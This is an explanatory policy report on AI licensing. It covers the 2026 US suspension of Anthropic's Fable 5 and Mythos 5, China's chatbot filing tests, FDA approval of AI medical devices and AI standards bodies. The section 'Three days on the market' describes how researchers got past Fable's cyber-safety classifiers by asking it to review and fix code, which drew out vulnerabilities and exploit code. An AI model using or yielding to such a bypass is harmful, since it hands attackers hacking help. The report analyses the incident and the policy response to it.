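Trump signed a scaled-back version, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026) directs agencies to develop classified tests of how well models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then decides which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and may help officials choose those partners.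 The aim is to let critical infrastructure operators strengthen their defences early. Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing a model.

Section 3(c) limits only what officials may do under section 3. Section 5 leaves every agency's existing legal powers intact, including export control. Like Mark and Scher, the law and policy journal Just Security said that any permit system would need a basis in statute. Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department claimed to have one.

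### Three days on the market

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few partners for defensive security work, while Fable 5 was for general use. Smaller AI systems called classifiers checked Fable 5's exchanges and blocked anything that looked like help with a cyberattack. Anthropic set them to block many harmless requests too, so that a trick that got slightly past them would usually reach only harmless material.

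Researchers at Amazon soon found such a trick. They essentially asked Fable to read some code and fix its flaws. It identified several vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit one. Amazon told Anthropic. Fortune (2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on 11 June during a call with White House officials about something else, and that they urged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. He did so that day, but added that he was concerned about the hacking abilities of every company's frontier models.

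Accounts of the next day differ. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), an Anthropic source said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" but giving no details. An official said the administration had already spent hours trying to persuade the company to withdraw the latest model. According to Digital Today, a Korean technology news site, the NSA had reviewed Amazon's findings, and Bessent told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "You're making the wrong decision." The Miami Herald reports that Sacks wrote that the administration had asked Amodei to fix the problem or remove the model, and that "Dario refused".

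Both sides could be partly right, since officials can argue for hours without providing evidence. Either way, Anthropic had little notice, because Jassy had spoken to Bessent only the day before.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter at 5:21 p.m. requiring it to get a licence before giving two of its AI models to any "foreign person" anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic faced criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed. Bloomberg saw a copy and reported that Lutnick did not explain why the restrictions were necessary (*Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, carried by News Times, 2026). Lutnick had not restricted access for Americans, but Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone.

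### A licence requirement by private letter

Lutnick had imposed the requirement with a confidential "is informed" letter. The Commerce Department has often used these letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) notes that Nvidia received such letters in 2025. Officials can issue a private letter quickly to stop a suspicious shipment while they write a public rule.

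This letter was much broader, requiring Anthropic to get a licence to serve any foreigner, whatever their country or purpose. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains the two powers that Lutnick cited. One allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The other allows a licence requirement when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials some factual basis for that fear, but it knows of no precedent for using these powers to cover all foreigners.

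Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House hearing in July that there had been no interagency review of the block and that the rules did not require one, according to S&P Global (2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary licence applications, but an "is informed" letter does not need their sign-off. Commerce therefore withdrew a product worldwide with less scrutiny than it might apply to the export of a single machine tool.

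### Is answering a prompt an export?

Suppose someone in Toronto asks Fable a question. The model's parameters stay on Anthropic's servers, and only the answer crosses the border. The Commerce Department treated this kind of access as an export of the model.

This contradicted the department's earlier guidance. Mayer Brown cites three of its advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, under which using software over the internet is not an export if the provider does not transfer technology or source code. Harvard Law Review adds that in 2016 the department said merely potential access to a technology does not "release" it. Congress is considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the department regulate remote access. The bill suggests, though it does not prove, that the department lacked that power in June.

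The department could reply that a foreign laboratory can train its own model on Fable's answers, so access to enough answers is almost as good as a copy. Harvard Law Review counters that programmers can sometimes work backwards from object code to source code, yet the rules on releasing technology to foreigners inside the United States exclude object code. The reply also doesn't match officials' apparent worry that hackers would use Fable, rather than that rivals would copy it.

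Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, has suggested a theory that fits this worry better, in which an individual answer might count as controlled technology if it contained information necessary to develop an item already under export control. But Lutnick's letter restricted whole models, not particular answers. Rozenshtein still considered the legal authority plausible, though he called the facts murky, in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), published three days after the order. The department's position was probably strongest for foreign employees who could handle the models' parameters, and weakest for ordinary users.

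No court ruled on whether the order was lawful. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June and asked a judge to cancel the order, as The Next Web (2026) reports. The government lifted the restrictions a week later and the company dropped its case, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, published by Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented the company. Suing does little to stop an order this short unless a judge can hear the case within days. The law is no clearer than before, and the department could send another developer the same letter.

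Congress took even longer to get answers. On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick 12 questions, published in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked whether unrestricted models had the same abilities, whether Anthropic had received the evidence and a chance to fix the problem, and what it would have to do to get the restriction lifted. A licensing statute would normally settle all of these matters in advance.

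At the July hearing, Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat, raised concerns about ad hoc enforcement. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that officials were making major policy through private letters instead of rules that apply to everyone. Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should scrutinise the bureau's policies rather than pay for more enforcement. Kessler replied that more regulation did not necessarily mean more national security.

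### How good was the evidence?

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) argues that officials overreacted to a minor flaw. The company later tested other models on the examples in Amazon's report. Several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried could also write the one piece of exploit code, even Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and much older model. If this is right, attackers could still get elsewhere almost everything that blocking Fable denied them.

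Officials could still have reasonably worried that one small gap in Fable's filters might be a sign of larger ones. Behind those filters, Fable was the same model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic says is better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Officials could restore access to Fable later, but they could not undo a serious attack on a hospital or power grid.

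But this argument applies to any very capable model with imperfect safeguards. Anthropic suspects that no developer can yet make safeguards that withstand every attempt to bypass them, and it warned that the same standard would halt nearly all new releases. The R Street Institute points out that all software has vulnerabilities that need patching. Jassy had told Bessent that other companies' models were a concern too, but the order named only Anthropic's.

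A short pause would have been easier to defend if officials had evidence of a wider bypass. They may have had some, but they have not published it. When Jayapal asked about Jassy's reported warning, Kessler said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks, and said CAISI does such assessments. According to Anthropic, CAISI has tested both the original safeguards and their replacements and agrees that they are extraordinarily strong. CAISI could believe that and still think the remaining risk is too high. But almost all the public evidence comes from Anthropic, which had a lot of money at stake, so outsiders can't tell whether the order prevented any harm.

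The episode also suggests that a check before release might not have prevented the trouble. Before the launch, Anthropic, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private groups had together spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards. None had found a universal jailbreak, a trick that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. A licensing agency might well have approved Fable on that record, and Amazon's researchers could still have found their trick a few days later.

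Officials and Anthropic had no agreed rule for how serious a flaw must be before a company has to withdraw a model already on sale. Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft would score each jailbreak on how much it adds to what attackers can already do, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could obtain it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's trick would score low on the first measure, because weaker models could do the same. It might score higher on the last, because asking a model to fix code takes little imagination. A scale like this would have given the two sides specific criteria to argue about on 12 June, though a regulator shouldn't rely on one written only by developers.

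### How the models came back

Lutnick allowed Mythos 5 back first. On 26 June he exempted a list of organisations from the licence requirement, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's own. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that the list included more than 100 American institutions. Fable remained restricted, although it had much stronger safeguards. Releasing Mythos first makes sense if officials thought of the models as weapons, since they knew who would have Mythos but could not know who would use Fable. Semafor also reports that officials had worried about Mythos reaching partners too closely linked to China.

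Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* reports. He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding. Lutnick in effect described a licensing decision when he wrote on X that his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5" (quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*).

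Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside government testers, and computing power for their research. These promises seem useful, and some continued earlier work. But the company negotiated in private while its two best models were off the market, which is the kind of bargaining that critics of licensing fear. Nothing published suggests that officials asked for changes to the models' political views, though outsiders would probably not have found out if they had.

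A department spokesman told Semafor that it had taken "just two weeks" to address the security concerns and keep America in the lead. The FDA takes much longer to review a drug, but officials still took 18 days to lift a restriction they had imposed about a day after Jassy's warning. The shutdown hurt people who used the models to defend computer systems, according to CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic policy. European officials and other American allies complained to Semafor about depending on decisions made in Washington.

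Anthropic still said the government should be able to block unsafe models through a process set by statute that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

### OpenAI's turn

While Fable was still offline, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6. It was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before release, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

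OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the company had thought it might need to stagger the release, but had not expected the government to approve each customer. On 26 June, OpenAI launched the model to around 20 companies that the government had approved. It said it was cooperating because this seemed the quickest way to a wider release, but objected to such a process becoming "the long-term default". The public got the model on 9 July, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026).

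The GPT-5.6 delay went more smoothly than the order against Anthropic because companies did not yet rely on the model. That favours talking to developers before a launch over recalling a model afterwards. But OpenAI had just seen what happened to a competitor that refused a request. Kessler, the official in charge of the alternative to voluntary cooperation, also told the House hearing that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not cooperate. This makes it hard to call the request to OpenAI voluntary.

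The request to OpenAI also makes it less likely that officials were simply punishing Anthropic, which had been fighting the Pentagon since February. That remains possible, because Anthropic received an order backed by criminal penalties rather than a request. Both cases happened within a month and concerned hacking, so they are weak evidence of how officials would handle a model that could help someone make a pathogen. They are also weak evidence of how a licensing statute would work, since an agency could then have more staff, published tests and a deadline, but might take far longer than two weeks.

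### The unpublished framework

Executive Order 14409 gave officials 60 days to design the voluntary review. On 3 August the White House said it had met the deadline but would not describe the resulting framework, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Officials went over the framework with companies the next day. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that they planned to show it only to participating companies, so other developers and allied governments would have to guess at its contents. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that outsiders did not know, among other things, which models it covers.

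The public has lost another source of information. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites a Wall Street Journal report that officials told CAISI to pause publication of its model reviews while agencies carried out the order.

It is sensible for officials to keep their hacking tests secret, because developers could train models to do well on published tests and attackers might learn something from them. But officials could keep the tests secret and still publish which models need review, how long a review lasts, who makes the decision and how a company can challenge it.

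Think tanks on both the right and the left now call the system licensing in practice. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) complained in June that nobody, including the administration, knew what a developer had to do to get approval. The left-leaning Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* warns that officials could secretly give the Republican National Committee early access to a model before an election and refuse it to the Democrats, though it offers no evidence that anyone has done this. It also accepts that the June order may have been legitimate and that a president may need the power to restrict a model temporarily. It recommends that Congress require disclosure and court review whenever a president uses that power, and perhaps give itself the power to overrule the decision.

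"Licensing" is slightly too strong a word, because no law requires Larkfield to ask anyone before launching Heron. But Larkfield would probably ask anyway, because it would have no published standard for judging whether the Commerce Department might restrict the model after launch.

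## What has happened where AI already needs approval?

China's rules for generative AI and America's rules for AI medical devices have both been in force long enough to have a track record, although officials designed neither for the dangers that most worry supporters of licensing. A company that plans to launch a chatbot in China can read many of the requirements it will have to meet in advance, which American developers could not do in June 2026.

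### Registering a chatbot in China

Since August 2023, companies in China have had to file public generative AI services with regulators if the services could shape opinion or mobilise people. Officials call the whole process filing, but it works much like a licence. Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*, describe two filings. The company files its algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, and the generative service with the regulator's provincial office. The company must then complete the service's filing at national level. A company that only builds an app on someone else's filed model registers the app locally, and the app must display the model's name and number.

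The safety assessment is based on a technical standard, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China. It lists 31 risks. Eight are political or social, such as inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, harming the national image or promoting pornography. Nine are kinds of discrimination, and most of the rest concern matters such as copyright, privacy and defamation. The last two are inaccurate and unhelpful answers in sensitive services such as medicine. No category covers growing pathogens, hacking or escaping human control, though an official could perhaps fit some of these under "endangering national security".

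Whoever carries out the assessment builds three banks of questions and draws a random sample from each.

| What the test measures | Smallest permitted bank | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers free of all 31 risks | 2,000 questions | 1,000 | At least 90% |
| Refusal of questions the model should refuse | 500 questions | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Refusal of questions the model should answer | 500 questions | 300 | At most 5% refused |

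The third test stops a company from passing with a model that refuses everything sensitive. Its questions must cover China's political system, history and heroic martyrs, and the model has to give acceptable answers on these subjects. An American regulator could test Heron's hacking filters in a similar way, by setting one limit on the dangerous requests they let through and another on the harmless requests they block.

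The 90% pass mark is less lenient than it sounds because it applies to the model's raw answers, and the company must also screen what users type and cut off those who repeatedly enter forbidden material. The overall score can still hide a serious gap. The standard sets a minimum of 50 questions on promoting terrorism. If a bank of 2,000 questions had exactly 50 and the model answered all of them unacceptably, it would lose only 2.5 percentage points. It would probably also pass the refusal test, where the minimum of 20 questions on that risk makes up 4% of the bank.

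The standard leaves updates largely to the company, which must repeat its own assessment after an important change to the model. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026) lists only one service that changed its filing in September and October 2026, when more than 1,100 were already on the register. Most updates therefore probably never reach the national regulator. Companies do sometimes file when a service expands to a new kind of hardware. Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026) links to a report that Apple's AI service had completed a filing to cover tablets and laptops.

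### Has registration held Chinese companies back?

China had 64 registered AI services in December 2023 and 302 a year later (Cui, 2025). By the end of October 2026, the Cyberspace Administration of China had counted 1,245, plus 955 apps with local registration. Registrations of services rose from about 37 a month in 2025 to 50 a month in the first ten months of 2026.

These figures give little support to critics who expect approval requirements to stifle an industry. But the regulator's notice does not include how many applicants failed or gave up, or how long the successful ones waited, so the count cannot show whether the rules discourage start-ups. Local registration is less demanding for a small company, but it requires building on a model that another company has already filed. This could increase reliance on a few shared models, which Narayanan and Kapoor worry about.

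Large companies helped write the standard, which fits the critics' warnings about regulatory capture. The drafters include Baidu and the cloud businesses of Alibaba and Huawei, but also DeepSeek, MiniMax and 01.AI, which were all young companies at the time.

The warning that officials will use a veto to control speech fits China much better. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology's *Translation Snapshot Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards* traces the standards to leaders' concern about content that the Communist Party finds objectionable, and expresses doubt about how closely companies will follow them in the rush to release new models. But China censored the internet long before it had chatbots, so the filing system is probably a tool of that censorship rather than its cause. A country with independent courts might use a licence differently.

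Registration has not stopped Chinese companies from publishing some of the world's best open-weight models. One likely reason is that the standard defines a provider as someone who offers a service through an interface, such as a chat window or a connection for programmers. A company that only posts a model's parameters for download does not obviously fit that definition. This is good for open development, but it makes the check weakest for open-weight releases, which nobody can reverse.

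China's experience provides little evidence about whether a government could screen for catastrophic dangers. A grader can usually tell from a single answer whether it insults a national hero, but testing whether a model's advice would help someone grow a pathogen would require a trial with people and perhaps a laboratory. A regulator can also tolerate a few forbidden opinions getting through, so a sample of 1,000 questions is adequate for screening opinions, though it is far too small to test for rare catastrophic failures.

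### Authorising AI medical devices in the United States

The FDA regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose or treat patients. A company can get such software onto the market in three main ways.

The most common route is 510(k) clearance, in which the company shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. If nothing similar exists and the risk is low or moderate, the company can use the De Novo route and show directly that the device is safe and effective. The riskiest devices need premarket approval, the route closest to the FDA's process for drugs.

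The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* counts 1,614 devices on the FDA's list in September 2026. FDA Law Blog's *FDA’s Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies* reports that 96% of the 1,247 devices on an earlier list came through the 510(k) route, which clears a device by comparison with an older one. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* points out that this route does not require a company to test its device on people in advance. The older device may itself have been cleared by comparison, so a long series of clearances can depend on thin evidence for the first device.

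Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, looked for trials of every AI medical device authorised up to December 2025. They could link only 34 of the 1,357 to a registered trial. Of those, 12 had posted results, and only three had measured an outcome that matters directly to patients, such as death, serious illness or quality of life. Three of the 1,059 radiology devices had a registered trial.

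These numbers somewhat understate the evidence. The researchers found trials through links on FDA summary pages, so they would have missed any the pages left out. Many companies also test software on stored scans, which is a reasonable way to find out whether it spots tumours, but not whether patients live longer. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used a broader definition of a clinical study and found one for 505 of 903 devices.

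Ren and colleagues then checked which devices companies had recalled by August 2024. A recall can be a correction, such as a software fix, or removal from the market. Companies had recalled 2.6% of the devices with a clinical study and 7.8% of those without one. Supporters of testing would expect this gap, but it is based on 30 recalls, and the two groups differed in other ways. Devices that combined software with hardware had a recall rate of 12.1%, compared with 2.1% for software alone. After adjusting for such differences, the researchers estimated that a typical combined device had a 3.7% chance of recall within a year with a clinical study and 4.9% without one. The uncertainty ranges for these estimates overlap almost completely.

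So the study gives only weak support to the claim that clinical testing prevents recalls. It may also understate the benefit of testing, because a device that misses tumours might never be recalled if nobody notices.

The missing trials weaken the claim that a veto makes companies produce evidence. The FDA can refuse any of these devices, yet few companies ran a registered trial, because the usual route did not require one. Abulibdeh and colleagues add that investors reward clearance and insurers pay for cleared devices whether or not anyone has shown that patients benefit. A weak certificate can therefore remove a reason to look for better evidence. A licensing law that let Larkfield argue that Heron resembled an approved model would probably have the same effect, even if the regulator had full power to refuse approval.

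Critics of licensing also get limited support, because the approval requirement has not kept AI out of American hospitals. But the 510(k) route is so much less demanding than drug approval that its record cannot show how a strict review would affect frontier models.

### Updates with permission in advance

A medical device maker once needed a new application for many significant software changes. Since 2022, American law has let the FDA authorise a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The plan describes the changes the company expects to make, the tests each change must pass and the risks it might create. The company can then make those changes without applying again.

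Suppose a company makes a program that looks for tumours in lung scans, and wants to retrain it each year on images from new scanners. The plan might require the new version to find at least 92% of the tumours in a fixed set of 1,000 scans, with no more false alarms than before. If the new version passes, the company can ship it that day, but if it finds only 90%, the company must keep selling the old one. A version that also looked for heart disease would fall outside the plan and need a new application.

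This is close to the rule that might suit Heron, with a short set of tests after every update and a full review only after a large change. It works for the lung program because the maker knows its purpose and can say roughly how it will change. Larkfield might not know what Heron's next version could do until after training it. The FDA sees a similar difficulty with generative AI in medicine. DHInsights' *FDA floats “board exam” model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026) reports that the agency wants advice on several questions, including what to do when a company cannot fully specify changes in advance.

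### The missing chatbots

By September 2026 the FDA had authorised no device that used generative AI. MedTech Dive reports that companies have concentrated on products the rules don't cover, such as administrative tools. "No one really wants to be the guinea pig," said Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at Honigman. General chatbots fall outside the FDA's control because their makers do not sell them as medical devices, but in one study nearly a quarter of people who used language models said they used them for mental health.

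Critics of approval can say that it has kept supervised medical products off the market while people turn to unsupervised ones. Supporters can answer that caution is sensible because nobody yet knows how to show that a medical chatbot is safe, and that the problem is the exemption for general chatbots. Either way, a rule based on a product's stated purpose works badly when one product can do almost anything. This supports checking the underlying model, though checking it for every medical use would be an enormous task.

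The FDA is also experimenting with letting products reach patients sooner. In a pilot programme called TEMPO, some companies can collect data from real patients without prior authorisation. One of them, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy through phone calls with an AI voice.

### Licensing a model as if it were a doctor

Some health policy researchers think the device rules are the wrong starting point. Bressman, Shachar, Stern and Mehrotra (2025) ask in *Software as a Medical Practitioner*, a short article in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, whether governments should license clinical AI as they license practitioners. They note that the FDA's framework has mostly dealt with narrow tasks. According to Penn LDI's *U.S. Health Care Has a Decision-Making Problem. Can AI Help?*, a modern medical chatbot might combine one company's model with another's fine-tuning and a third's add-on software,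 leaving nobody clearly accountable.

CHLPI's *FDA approval for AI isn't working* describes a proposal in which the developer would get a licence for the base model, with a defined scope of practice. The model would first have to reach minimum scores in the areas where it would work, then go through a period of supervised practice in an accredited clinic. After that, it would be retested regularly.

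In an interview with Penn LDI, Bergman describes a related proposal with a more exact standard. A model for a rural clinic would have to match or beat the median human candidate on all three parts of the US medical licensing exam. Doctors would then review its cases during a trial period. After that, it might take patients' histories and suggest next steps, but not prescribe without a clinician. Its licence would last a year or two.

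Supervised practice is much more valuable than the exam. An early version of ChatGPT passed the medical licensing exam in 2023, but few people would have let it run a clinic. A person who scores well usually also has years of training and common sense, which the exam doesn't need to measure, but a model can get the same score without them.

Supervision has limits too. Even after 3,000 reviewed cases without a dangerous mistake, the true rate of such mistakes could be as high as one in 1,000. A new doctor with that error rate would harm a few patients a year, but a model that treated a million people could harm 1,000, perhaps all in the same way.

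In August 2026 the FDA took up part of the idea in a discussion paper. The paper suggests a "competency assessment" in which a device would first take benchmark tests and then have its performance confirmed in clinical use. The benchmarks would cover medical knowledge, safety behaviour and communication, and the pass mark might be the performance of a median clinician. Developers of general models could also give the FDA confidential files about their models to help it assess devices that other companies build on them.

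The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* is far from a rule, and it leaves open whether the agency would need new legal powers. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some lawyers doubt the agency's authority over devices that can do a doctor's work. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that groups representing healthcare providers want developers, not doctors, to be held accountable for how such devices perform.

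American states license doctors, so they could act first. The Cicero Institute's *AI Medical Services Act Model Bill* (2026), a draft that the think tank offers to state legislatures, would create a two-year provisional licence and require insurance like a doctor's malpractice cover. Utah has already let a chatbot from Doctronic recommend renewals for nearly 200 drugs, and plans to phase out doctors' review of each case. JBizNews' *AI doctors should be licensed. Here’s a framework to do that* reports that the state's medical licensing board called for the pilot's immediate suspension and complained that it had learned of the pilot only after the launch.

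Even a well-run medical licence would reveal little about Heron's most serious risks. Patients in a supervised clinic do not ask for help with cyberattacks, and the doctors reviewing the cases would not be looking for such requests. A scope of practice also limits only what a clinic lets the model do. If Larkfield sold the same model elsewhere, or a thief copied it, the model would still have all its other abilities.

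## Should standards come before licences?

A licensing law would have to specify what a model such as Heron must achieve to get a licence. People who want technical standards to come first argue that nobody can write that part of the law yet. A criterion such as giving novices no substantial help with growing a pathogen needs an agreed measurement, so that two competent laboratories would reach the same verdict on the same model. Without one, officials have to rely on their own judgement, which leaves room for delay and political pressure, or on paperwork, which shows only that Larkfield followed a procedure.

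The July 2026 text of the U.S. House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) contains a criterion that nobody can yet measure. Under it, a company's precautions are adequate if they make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. Suppose Heron would bring benefits worth $20 billion and the catastrophe would do $1 trillion of damage. The benefits outweigh the risk only if the chance of catastrophe is below 2%. One assessor might estimate 1% and another 3%, and today's tests could not show which was right.

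Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy write in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that there is "no settled science of frontier assessment". Nguyen was the National Security Agency's chief AI officer, and Tabassi was chief AI adviser at NIST. They complain that evaluators don't report how uncertain their results are, and that a certificate issued on one day means little for a system that keeps changing.

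The standards-first argument applies to measuring a risk, but not to deciding how much of it to accept. Engineers could agree on how to run Larkfield's 200-novice trial. But whether Heron should fail at a gap of one percentage point or three depends on how much danger the public should tolerate, and a committee of engineers has no special authority to decide that. Congress or a regulator would still have to make that decision after the committee wrote its standard.

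### How people write a standard

A standard for the novice trial would have to say who counts as a novice, how long the participants have, what the comparison group may use, how hard the testers try to get around Heron's refusals, and who grades the plans. Each choice can change the result. Participants will probably get more out of Heron in two weeks than in two hours. METR's results for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how METR counted cheating, the sort of choice a standard would settle in advance. Ideally, the standard's writers would have several laboratories test the same model, find out why their results differ, and revise the instructions until the results agree.

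The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) works through national standards bodies. These bodies nominate experts to write the drafts, and the countries comment and vote. A standard passes if two-thirds of the participating countries that vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. Developing a standard usually takes about three years. ISO's best-known AI standard, ISO/IEC 42001, came out in 2023 and covers how an organisation should manage its AI work, but not how to test a model.

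NIST can move faster than an international standards body because it does not need other countries' votes. A law that took effect at the start of 2021 required NIST to write a framework for managing AI risks, and NIST published it two years later, after workshops and two public drafts. Companies are free to ignore the framework. CAISI, which is part of NIST, can publish guidance faster still. Its predecessor issued draft guidance on preventing the misuse of powerful models in July 2024 and a revised draft six months later. But a new administration can drop an agency's guidance much more easily than an international standard.

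The European Commission asks two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards that support a law. Their AI committee dates from 2021 and, according to CEN and CENELEC (2025), includes people from companies, universities and campaign groups. A working group agrees on a draft, national members and other interested people comment in a public enquiry, and the members then hold a formal vote. The Commission next checks whether the published standard reflects the law and, if so, lists it in the EU's Official Journal, according to its *General FAQ*.

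Anyone can join the public enquiry, but by then the experts have made most of the important choices. The AI Standards Hub notes that outsiders used to need insider access to committee meetings to get a clear picture of the European drafts, or had to piece one together from minutes. Employers also usually pay for their experts' time, and a large AI company can spare an engineer for three years more easily than a charity can.

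### Europe's late standards

The EU's AI Act is a good test of the argument because lawmakers set the dates when its legal duties would take effect before anyone had written the standards. Many of the duties depend on conformity assessment, which means checking a product against legal requirements before sale.

A company that sells software for ranking job applicants, which the Act treats as high-risk, must identify the risks, examine its training data for bias, write technical documentation, keep logs and let people oversee the system. It then assesses its own compliance, signs a declaration, puts the CE mark on the product and registers it in an EU database. A substantial change to the software normally requires a new assessment. This process is much weaker than drug approval because nobody outside the company has to approve the software before it goes on sale. An outside body must check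 some other products, including many medical devices that use AI.

The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but gives no number. A harmonised standard, which European bodies write at the Commission's request, could explain how to measure accuracy and how to decide what is appropriate. A company that follows a listed standard gets a presumption of conformity, which means regulators assume it has met the matching legal requirement unless they can show otherwise. A company can instead prove compliance in its own way, but then a regulator may disagree.

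The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated in October 2026, reports that the Commission requested the standards in May 2023, more than a year before the Act was final. The Commission set a deadline of April 2025, which CEN and CENELEC missed. They also missed an extended deadline, which the briefing gives as August 2025 and a Council of the EU presentation gives as August 2026. By October 2026, 41 months after the request, they had published one harmonised standard for high-risk systems. If the computation needed for a given AI capability falls sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, it would have fallen about 450-fold over those 41 months.

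The one finished standard, EN 18286, covers quality management, or how a company organises, documents and checks its own work. Digital Policy Alert dates its entry into force to 14 October. It was probably one of the easier standards to finish, because standards bodies have written similar documents for other industries for decades. It is also the one most concerned with paperwork. The committee has published 18 documents and has 35 in development, according to Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site. But the published ones include background reports and a standard on the competence of professional AI ethicists, neither of which would help anyone measure whether hiring software is accurate.

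The Digital Omnibus, an EU law that took effect in July 2026, amended the Act. It postponed the duties for high-risk uses such as hiring from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The missing standards were one of the stated reasons for the delay. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding and argues that the amendment only gave Brussels more time.

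This episode supports the standards-first argument fairly well. Lawmakers set a date, but the measurements were not ready in time and the date was postponed. However, the 2024 Act lets the Commission write "common specifications" itself if the standards bodies fail to deliver, so postponement was not the only option.

Unlike the EU's duties for hiring software, its rules for general-purpose models like Heron, which cause the most worry, took effect without any standard. They began to apply in August 2025, and enforcement started a year later, although the Commission has not even asked for standards on these models. It directs companies instead to a Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote in under a year after consulting the industry. Following the code brings no presumption of conformity. One reason the rules could start without a standard is that developers of the most capable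 models must test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents, but do not need permission to release them, so a regulator can demand test results before anyone has agreed on a pass mark.

### American laws that stop short of approval

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on frontier models. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compared them in June 2026, when the Illinois bill was awaiting the governor's signature. The laws require large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, report on each new model and tell the state about serious incidents. The table compares these laws with the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July.

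| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to report a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Highest ordinary fine | $1 million per violation | $3 million for a repeat violation | $3 million for a repeat violation | $1 million per violation per day |
| Outside audit | Not required | Not required | Required | Required every year |
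| Ownership details on file | Not required | Required | Required | Required |

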